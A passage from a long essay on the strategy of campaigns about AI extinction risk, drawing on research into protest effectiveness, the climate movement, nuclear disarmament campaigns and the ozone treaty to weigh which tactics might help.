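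This account relies heavily on the memories of deeply involved people, including Gould. It cannot separate the effects of despair from those of exhaustion or the deaths of so many members. Lambda Literary's review of *Moving Politics* also mentions disappointment with the drug AZT and a change of priorities in gay politics. Even so, the later years are a warning for campaigners on AI risk, some of whom believe that everyone may die within a few years. They may need a way to talk about despair before it sets them against each other.

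### The extinction message as a frame

David Snow and Robert Benford wrote in 1988 that a movement has three framing tasks: diagnosing the problem, including who is to blame; proposing a remedy; and giving people a reason to take part. The AI extinction message is clearest about the problem, that companies are building systems they may not be able to control, but the harm is still in the future. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, adds that AI's risks feel abstract and that most people like their chatbots.

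Blame is harder to assign. If competition drives the race, as the argument holds, each company can point to the others. Some company heads also give the same warnings as the campaigners. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, once said that people would suspect something was wrong if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First more simply blames "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". That gives people someone to be angry at, and it is fair to the extent that these investors and executives chose to race. But their replacements would face the same incentives, and naming individuals may invite threats against them.

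The proposed remedies tend to be either enormous or full of conditions. Transformer describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. They asked, roughly, for company heads to commit to pausing if everyone else did too. This is a sensible answer to the race between companies, but the condition makes it difficult to chant.

The message is weakest on what a supporter should do. Protest groups such as PauseAI and Pull the Plug give people something to join, but a newcomer still has to believe that joining would help. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, thinks people need little more convincing about superintelligence. "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference," he told Transformer. He wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities, which is recruitment through friends. He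 also wants campaigners to seek out people who are angry about data centres or worried about their children, and to build on the feeling that companies are changing society without anyone's consent.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that such a coalition may drop extinction from its demands, and that popular causes, such as a ban on data centres, do not always make good policy. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and will leave out the concerns of people who stay out of politics. Both could be right. If a county turns away a data centre and the company builds it in the next county, the refusal has done very little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

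Campaigners could partly avoid this difficulty by choosing demands that serve both groups. Mandatory independent safety tests, which most Americans already support, might protect a teenager from a harmful chatbot and also catch a model that could escape control. It is less clear whether someone who joined to keep a data centre out of her town would stay to campaign for safety tests.

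## Which movements succeed, and which tactics help

Whether someone thinks a tactic works depends on what they count as success. Keeping a data centre out of a county is a victory for the residents who opposed it, but hardly for a campaigner who fears human extinction.

### What counts as success

A movement can succeed by getting its opponents to recognise it as a group they must deal with, changing public opinion, or getting a law passed or a decision reversed. It can also be judged on whether the change lasts and does what its supporters wanted.

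A movement may achieve one of these without the others. According to Waging Nonviolence, Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to use AI in drone warfare, and Google backed out. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Laws and orders can also be short-lived. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people working on AI safety inside government helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office.

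In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied a sample of 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group won acceptance from its opponents and new advantages for the people it spoke for. Twenty groups won both, 22 won neither, six won only new advantages, and five won only acceptance. Goldstone (2004) points out that Gamson counted acceptance as a form of success even when a group achieved none of its policy goals. Acceptance alone would be worth little to a campaign to prevent human extinction.

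Of the 16 groups that wanted to replace their opponents, only one won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. Six of the eight groups that used violence won something, but eight is a very small number, and groups may have turned to violence because they were already strong. Gamson suggested that violence helped only when the public was inclined to excuse it.

### Why cause is hard to show

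People remember the movements that won. If 100 movements held marches and five succeeded, a historian who studied only those five would find that all of them had marched, but couldn't tell whether marching helped. Gamson avoided this problem by sampling obscure groups as well as famous ones.

Protest also tends to grow when change is already likely. Rising public concern can both draw more people to protests and lead parliament to pass a law, even if the protests had no effect on the law. Kolb adds in *Protest and Opportunities* that parties, interest groups and the news media influence the same decisions, so a movement's own effect is hard to isolate.

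Campaigners can easily get the order of events wrong. Waging Nonviolence says that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system misidentified, became a rallying point for activists who forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

Marco Giugni tracked protest and policy for the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements between 1977 and 1995. He found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies, according to Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*.

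### Overthrowing governments with and without violence

In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, went to a workshop on nonviolent resistance. The speakers cited successes such as Poland's Solidarity movement, but Chenoweth thought these might be exceptions, given failures such as Tiananmen Square. Maria Stephan, another participant, proposed that they work together to test how well nonviolent resistance works.

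Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains how they chose and judged them. A campaign needed at least 1,000 participants and had to seek to overthrow a regime, not just reform it. It counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

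These rules left out the American civil rights movement because it wanted reform, and they would have left out a campaign for AI safety laws for the same reason. India's independence movement counted as only a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns, 565 of which had ended by 2019. The list included campaigns for independence as well as campaigns against a government.

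| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failed | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 only | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people, so the soldiers, officials and business owners who keep a regime going are more likely to have friends among the protesters. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on a crowd in Belgrade, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin there.

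The political scientist Alexei Anisin objects that the original data omitted failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, according to the wiki article *3.5% rule*. He also says Chenoweth and Stephan ignored unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, in some campaigns they called nonviolent. Chenoweth has since helped expand and correct the data.

Another problem is that organisers choose their tactics. People often take up arms after peaceful protest has failed, so violent campaigns may have faced harder opponents from the start. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. But these measures can't capture everything the organisers knew about their chances.

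### The 3.5% rule

In 2013 Chenoweth told a TED audience that no government in the data had withstood a challenge from 3.5% of its population at a single peak event. Activists soon adopted the figure as a target. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people.

Two campaigns, in Brunei and Bahrain, have since turned out to be exceptions. Both failed despite passing 3.5%, and Bahrain's mobilised over 6% of the population between 2011 and 2014. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency, not a law. Campaigns can also succeed without reaching 3.5%, as most successful nonviolent ones did.

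The rule may also partly confuse cause and effect. In Granovetter's model of a crowd, many people join only after others have made it look safe. If a government is visibly about to fall, millions may come out because the campaign is winning. Organisers who brought out the same number by other means, such as a free concert, could not expect the same result.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen from 65% in the 1990s to under 34% since 2010. Chenoweth attributes this partly to the campaigns themselves. Their average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Campaigns have also relied more on demonstrations, which are now easy to organise online, and less on strikes and other forms of noncooperation that are harder for a government to outlast. Governments have also adapted, for example by purging officers whose loyalty they doubt.

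Movements that demand democracy may have done even worse. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, says that about 90% of them have failed since 2010. That is far worse than the figure for nonviolent campaigns in general, but the two figures presumably cover different movements or years.

### What rain shows about protest

Researchers can use rain to test whether larger protests change politics. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on the day of a protest doesn't depend on local politics. If politics later changes more in places that stayed dry than in similar places where it rained, the larger protests are a likely cause.

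*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009. The organisers had chosen the date in advance because it was the tax filing deadline. Where it rained, turnout was about 60% lower on average than in similar places, according to Quartz's *Political protests are effective but not for the reason you think*.

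Madestam and colleagues estimated that when an extra 0.1% of the population protested, the Republican vote share in the 2010 congressional elections rose by 1.9 percentage points. In a district with 700,000 people and 200,000 voters, that would mean 700 more protesters and roughly 3,800 more Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards.

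Madestam and colleagues think these surprisingly large effects of one afternoon came from the organizing that followed. In one study, most of the activists first got involved at the rally, and strangers who met there started many local groups. These groups then raised money and campaigned until the election. If they are right, a rally with no follow-up meeting may achieve much less.

The method assumes that rain affected the election only by changing the size of the rallies. But bad weather might also have made a rally look gloomy on the local news. Rain also falls on neighbouring counties together, so 542 rallies provide far fewer than 542 independent comparisons. To check whether the result was due to chance, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008 without rallies. None of those dates produced an effect as large.

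The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5% more of the vote. To study the effect of violent protests, he used differences in rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination. He estimated that the violence moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon.

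Wasow attributes the difference largely to news coverage. Reporters tended to write about civil rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, and about crime and disorder when protesters started the violence. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in late 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963, the year of the Birmingham protests. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, 41% were most concerned about crime and disorder.

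The range from 1.5 to 7.9% is wide, and the lower figure would have mattered much less in 1968. Violence also does not always have this effect. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that local voters became more supportive of school spending after the 1992 Los Angeles riots. Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics has changed greatly since the 1960s, and that riots then were far more destructive than recent unrest.

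Studies of this quality are rare. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, kept only three of the five studies of protest and voting that the research group Social Change Lab considered the best available. Wasow's study and the one on the Tea Party were among those kept. The two it excluded had found only a correlation between protest and voting.

### Disruption and the radical flank

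Protesters who block a road get far more attention than those who hand out leaflets, but they also anger drivers. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked a highway or vandalised property, because they thought these tactics were immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less.

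In other experiments, with British, American and Polish participants, people who disliked the protesters supported the protesters' demands as much as before. These results conflict with Feinberg's, and the difference may depend on how well people already know the issue. Someone with a firm view on abortion is unlikely to change it because protesters blocked traffic, but AI safety may be new to her, so a protest could affect her view of it more.

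Radicals may also affect how the public sees other groups in the same movement. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) recounts that the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations made to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that moderate organisations received much more money in the late 1960s, when radical groups were becoming prominent.

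If Wasow is right that the violence of those same years drove white voters towards Nixon, the moderates could gain donors while the cause lost elections.

In 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues, including Feinberg, tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. So a roadblock can reduce support for the group responsible while increasing support for a more moderate group.

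The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. In November 2022 its members spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

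The change is small, and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news. A United Nations climate conference took place during the same two weeks, and people who followed it may have become more aware of both groups for that reason. Among people who had felt little connection with moderate climate groups, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies.

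Social Change Lab reviewed the research on protest and recommended nonviolence, large numbers and favourable outside conditions, and found only limited evidence on radical flanks, according to Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*.

### What the climate protests achieved

In August 2018, 15-year-old Greta Thunberg skipped school to sit outside the Swedish parliament. Within about a year, millions of students had joined school strikes around the world. In Britain, Extinction Rebellion occupied roads and bridges in central London in April 2019, and newspapers mentioned the group more than 4,000 times that month.

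Public opinion and law both changed quickly. By June about a quarter of Britons named the environment among the country's top issues, a record at the time. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June it passed a law committing the country to net zero emissions by 2050.

In October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch, the government asked its climate advisers to look into a net zero target, though campaigners often credit the protests with this law. The protests may have made the law easier to pass or harder to delay, but they did not achieve Extinction Rebellion's goal of net zero by 2025.

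Extinction Rebellion used the 3.5% rule in its strategy, which in Britain would have meant more than two million people. It never came close to that number. The website Resilience calls this use of the rule controversial, because the rule comes mainly from campaigns against regimes in the Global South. The group also lost goodwill in October 2019, when activists stopped trains at rush hour in a mainly working-class part of London and angry passengers dragged the activists off. Waging Nonviolence (2022) says this action probably hurt the group, and perhaps the whole British climate movement. Press attention to the group fell when the pandemic began.

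In April 2023, newspapers gave more coverage to Just Stop Oil's disruptions than to a peaceful Extinction Rebellion march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. Berglund and colleagues found that articles on oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil.

In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 of them could say roughly what it was demanding. The survey was not representative, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Most coverage of the group was about disruption and crime. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of it, while concern about climate change stayed about as high as before.

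In 2023 support for banning new oil and gas licences fell, mostly among Conservative voters, but it had recovered by February 2025. A new Labour government adopted the ban, and in March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it had won and would end its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues think that the group helped make licences a political issue, but that nobody can say whether the parties would have taken different positions without it.

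The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, and in 2024 a judge sentenced five members of the group to four or five years in prison. The three researchers concluded that the group may have contributed to this repression, even though two of them had belonged to other climate groups that used civil disobedience and might have been inclined to judge it kindly.

### How far this applies to AI

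Most of this evidence comes from campaigns to topple a government or to win rights that a group had been denied. Restraining AI is a different kind of goal because the limits would have to last for years, whereas a dictator can fall quickly. A company or country that ignored the limits could also undo much of their benefit. The 3.5% rule is therefore almost no help in estimating how many people such a campaign would need.

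Chenoweth's explanation for why nonviolence works may be more useful than the success rates. In recent work with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking, Chenoweth has found that campaigns can succeed with few participants if they win over the right people and others follow. AI companies depend on skilled engineers who would be hard to replace, and the Google employees who opposed Project Maven had this kind of power over their employer. But an engineer who refuses to build a dangerous model may leave the work to a rival company, as Google left Maven to others.

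Other forms of pressure would probably be weaker than they were in the civil rights movement. A boycott is difficult when people like the product and use it at work. Marchers in Birmingham won sympathy partly because television showed police attacking them. Footage of a security guard escorting a campaigner out of a lobby will not have the same effect.

Public opinion already favours safety rules. Giugni found that a movement needs political allies as well as public support, and AI campaigners have fewer allies. The Tea Party could turn its rallies into votes for Republicans, but many Americans trust neither party on AI.

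AI's low salience could be a reason to try disruptive protest, because Just Stop Oil probably got newspapers to write about licences. Insulate Britain, which blocked roads to demand better-insulated homes, seems to have had a similar effect. Social Change Lab told Transformer that the group failed by its own account, but that moderate groups working on insulation then made progress. But people already knew what insulation was and why it might help. If they know little about AI safety, a roadblock may be the first thing they associate with it.

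Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers to compare his cause with the British campaign against slavery. That campaign is in some ways a closer match, because the slave trade was profitable and involved several countries. Campaigners combined mass petitions with lobbying in Parliament, and Miller told Transformer that they changed the public's mind very quickly. But he has chosen a movement that won, and winning took decades. The main committee against the trade formed in 1787, Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and slavery ended in most of the empire about three decades later. Other countries kept trading in slaves after the British ban, and Britain spent decades using treaties and naval patrols to stop them.

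## Fear in the campaigns against nuclear weapons and ozone loss

Frightened people campaigned against nuclear weapons in three waves, and treaties followed two of them. A treaty also followed the alarm over the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. But the campaign that relied most on fear won almost nothing, so these cases are weaker evidence that fear works than they appear.

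### Scientists who set out to frighten people

After American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bombs wanted an international body to control atomic energy. They thought a frightened public would demand one. "I write this to frighten you," the chemist Harold Urey told readers of Collier's magazine in January 1946, adding that every scientist he knew was frightened too.

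*Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) shows that appeals to fear about nuclear weapons were deliberate. The office manager of a scientists' group in Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little" while giving them some science. An editor at Reader's Digest told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that fear was probably necessary to break public apathy. In 1947 the magazine published an account of an imaginary atomic explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing within six weeks, some of them crushed as the crowds fled.

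Thousands of Americans studied the plan for international control and wrote to Congress about it. They got a law that put American atomic energy under civilian control, but no international agreement. When President Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, wrote in 1951 that the scientists had left people "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way out.

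Urey had set aside his research to campaign for a world government that would control the bomb. According to *Harold C. Urey*, a profile in the magazine Distillations, he was worn out by early 1947, and the failure of talks with the Soviet Union had pushed him towards the more hawkish view that the United States had to keep its nuclear superiority. The same fear can lead people to want the bomb abolished or to want more bombs for their own side.

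Witte's model of fear appeals helps explain why building a bigger arsenal won out over international control. International control depended on the Soviet Union, and an American who favoured it could do little more than write letters, whereas the US government could build more weapons by itself.

Boyer goes further and argues that the arms race and the anti-Soviet hysteria of the early Cold War had roots in the terror the scientists had cultivated. This is hard to show, because the Soviet Union was building its own bomb regardless of how Americans felt, and the Korean War would have alarmed Americans even without Urey's warnings. *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia article, describes a rival Communist-led movement that attacked only Western nuclear policy and purportedly collected 2.5 million American signatures. That movement probably made independent campaigners easier to dismiss,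 and a calmer campaign might well have failed too.

### Radioactive milk and children's teeth

In 1954 the United States began a series of hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific that spread radioactive fallout around the world. The fallout included strontium-90, which can cause cancer. The body treats strontium much like calcium, so it passed from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones and teeth.

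Scientists could measure strontium-90 even though nobody could see it. In 1958, a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and they eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen during the years of nuclear testing. This gave mothers who had never thought much about nuclear strategy a reason to worry about what their children ate.

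The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started campaigning in 1957. In May 1960, thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a SANE rally against the arms race, and 5,000 then marched to the United Nations. Two years later, the group ran a newspaper advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known paediatrician, looked down anxiously at a small child.

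SANE's central demand was easy to understand, and a government could meet it by stopping its nuclear tests. The demand was also popular. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing then in force. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Boyer thinks fear of fallout, which activist groups turned into political pressure, played a crucial role in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* also describes scientists as essential to limiting tests, after their earlier attempts to influence the government had failed. But the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war and given both leaders reason to seek an agreement.

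Agreement was also easier because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. Underground tests were easier to hide or to mistake for earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviets would accept no more than three, and the treaty did not cover underground tests. The tests it banned were the ones that contaminated milk, but they were also the easiest to detect, so it is difficult to say how much of the result was due to fear.

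The treaty did much more for public health than for disarmament. The physicist Bernard Feld called it an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, though the comparison is a little unfair because the temporary halt had covered nearly three of the earlier years. Some of the underground explosions were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

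### Why activity fell after 1963

The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded. In a 1969 Gallup poll about the country's most important problems, 63% of people mentioned the Vietnam War and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. SANE dropped the word "nuclear" from its name the same year.

Boyer gives several reasons. The test ban and later treaties made it look as if governments were dealing with the problem. Relations between the superpowers had also improved, so people had some reason to think war was less likely, even as the arsenals grew. With testing underground and missiles in silos and submarines, television had little to show. Enthusiasm about nuclear power gave the atom a better image.

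The government was also promoting deterrence, the theory that neither side would attack if each could destroy the other in return. If the theory was right, disarmament might make war more likely, so worried citizens could no longer be sure that marching was the safer choice. A small group of specialists conducted the debate in language few outsiders could follow.

Much of the remaining activism shifted to the Vietnam War. At the University of Wisconsin, a student group founded to oppose nuclear testing abandoned the subject in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about the war. But the escalation that made Vietnam a mass issue came in February 1965, after the Student Peace Union had disbanded. The treaty probably explains the sudden fall in activity better than the war does, and the war probably explains why activity did not recover.

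### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, the US government did much to revive fear of nuclear war. President Reagan increased military spending and warned that the Soviet Union was better able to fight a nuclear war than the United States. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, said that people could survive one by digging holes and covering them with doors and dirt, provided there were "enough shovels to go around". *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a late-1981 poll in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

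In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became known as the nuclear freeze. People could support it without understanding missile ranges or warhead counts, and they did not have to favour disarming alone, because it would bind both sides. On 12 June 1982 more than 500,000 people rallied in New York. That November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983.

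Support reached about eight in ten in some polls, but about as many people suspected the Soviet Union would not keep to an agreement. Someone who held both views might say yes to a pollster and still vote for Reagan, who promised strength and carried 49 of the 50 states in 1984.

### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the people in Kansas and Missouri who live through it. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million.

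Freeze groups had obtained copies of the film in advance and saw a chance to recruit. They organised viewing parties with discussion guides, and leaders wanted advertisements to list local organisers' telephone numbers so that upset viewers could call somebody nearby. This approach was consistent with fear research. But ABC refused to show one group's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

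Many people expected panic. Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and activist doctors cleared their schedules for the next day. Some viewers were badly shaken, but the telephone lines set up to calm them received few calls.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely than before to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

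That combination fits poorly with Witte's model, which would predict avoidance, but the survey measured only intentions. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity around it. The news may also have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks three days after the broadcast.

In a second study, *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening the film aired, some before it and some after. They report that views on arms and nuclear war did not change. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Reagan unexpectedly gained support, which they describe as a rally round the flag.

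One plausible explanation for the gain is that the film showed what a nuclear war would do but left viewers to decide how to prevent one. As soon as it ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC to say that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy existed to prevent it. A frightened viewer could accept all of that and feel that the president was already dealing with the danger. Reagan's arsenal offered a ready remedy for that fear, as the hydrogen bomb had in 1950.

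There is little evidence about how long any effect lasted. Six months later, the New York Times talked to high school students from New York and Chicago. One, who was about to vote for the first time, thought the film had helped make nuclear weapons a major factor in deciding how to vote. Another said his friends had discussed it for a few days and then lost interest.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak when they list *The Day After* among films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public, and they also say it affected policy. Schofield and Pavelchak's study is evidence that the film changed how people felt and what they intended to do, but not that it mobilised them. The great march, the state votes and the House resolution all came before the broadcast. Most people also already supported a nuclear freeze, which limited how many more the film could win over.

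Reagan feared nuclear war, as the marchers in New York did. He saw the film and later wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". According to Overpeck, it made him want faster research on his Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, and he still sent new missiles to Europe.

### What the freeze achieved

The superpowers never agreed to a freeze. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which went further in one respect by abolishing a class of missiles, including those Reagan had sent to Europe. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty.

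Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, argues that protest forced Reagan to soften his language and negotiate. He argues that it also influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took ideas from Western peace campaigners and scientists. Jeffrey Knopf made a narrower claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that protest helped bring American governments to the negotiating table. It is easier to show that protest led a government to negotiate than that it determined what the government agreed to.

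Others credit military pressure. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. He deployed the American missiles in 1983 despite enormous protests in Europe, and four years later the Soviet Union accepted much the same deal. They argue that the Americans would have had nothing to trade if the protesters had stopped the deployment. A freeze would also have left the Soviet missiles in place.

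The timing doesn't fit this account well. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before Gorbachev, faced the same missiles and did not give way. The concessions came after Gorbachev took power in 1985, with a weak economy to repair and a different view of what made his country secure. He seems to have been the most important single cause. But the treaty also needed Reagan's agreement, and some American conservatives fiercely opposed it. Years of protest had made arms control popular, which probably made it easier for Reagan to accept the deal. The case that protest changed Soviet policy is weaker.

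American activism began to fade before the treaty. Boyer says that Reagan undercut the freeze in March 1983 by proposing his missile shield, which promised safety through technology without having to trust the Soviet Union. Gorbachev's reforms then made war seem much less likely. By 1989 Boyer's students barely remembered the movement, and one who had gone to the New York rally with her mother thought that 50,000 people had been there.

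People had better reasons to relax this time than after the 1963 treaty, when the arsenals kept growing. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986 at around 70,000 and then fell for decades, although thousands remain.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that a family of apparently harmless gases could damage the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and pushed deodorant out of spray cans. They were so stable that they could drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms (Cl). Ozone (O₃) would then be lost in two steps:

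1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, and manufacturers dismissed the threat from CFCs as unproven. But Americans could respond by buying a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray, and many did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when manufacturers already had cheap alternatives.

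As with the test ban, the partial remedy took the subject out of the news. Companies kept increasing their use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its earlier peak. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels above their station were about a third lower than in earlier decades. NASA turned satellite measurements into coloured maps with a dark patch over Antarctica, and people began to call it a hole. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Every country has since joined, and scientists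 expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had frightened governments into acting. He wrote that the negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions because scientists had not established what caused it. NASA announced the strongest evidence against CFCs two weeks after the signing. The pictures of the hole may still have influenced politicians and voters, but they cannot have settled the scientific argument in Montreal.

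Inside the Reagan administration, the risk of skin cancer helped win the argument for cutting CFCs less through emotion than through a cost-benefit calculation. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that without controls, ozone loss could cause more than three million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. Reagan's economic advisers compared the value of preventing such deaths with the cost of the cuts, and concluded that the cuts were well worth it. The public was alarmed enough to ridicule the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, when newspapers reported that he had suggested relying on hats and sunglasses instead.

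Industry also stopped resisting. A few companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. Rules for every country suited DuPont better than another American ban that left its foreign competitors alone, and CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue. Substitutes for refrigeration were not ready in 1987, but the company thought it could produce them within about five years if regulation created a market. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries had less to gain by refusing to join.

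Fear probably had its greatest effect on the ozone problem in the 1970s, when it changed what people bought. By 1987 the remaining obstacles were mostly commercial and diplomatic.

### How AI compares

The table sets these cases beside the risk of losing control of AI.

| Danger | Visibility | Personal harm | Specific demand | Substitute | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–47 | Photographs of ruined cities | In a future war | International control of atomic energy | None for its military use | One government |
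| Fallout, 1954–63 | Invisible, but measurable in milk and teeth | Already under way, above all for children | Stop testing | Underground tests | Mainly three governments |
| Nuclear arms race, early 1980s | Memories of Hiroshima; films | In a future war | Both sides freeze their arsenals | Existing weapons | Mainly two governments |
| Ozone loss, 1974–87 | Satellite maps, from 1985 | Skin cancer | Ban CFC sprays, then cut all CFCs | Available for sprays, expected for other uses | A few chemical companies |
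| Loss of control of AI | No agreed image | In the future, with no agreed date | Several, from safety tests to a halt | Weaker or narrower systems, for some uses | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries |

Four past cases that differ in several ways are too few to show which feature mattered most. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica would have done much less to get CFCs restricted if there had been no substitute for them, and the photographs of Hiroshima did not lead to international control of nuclear weapons.

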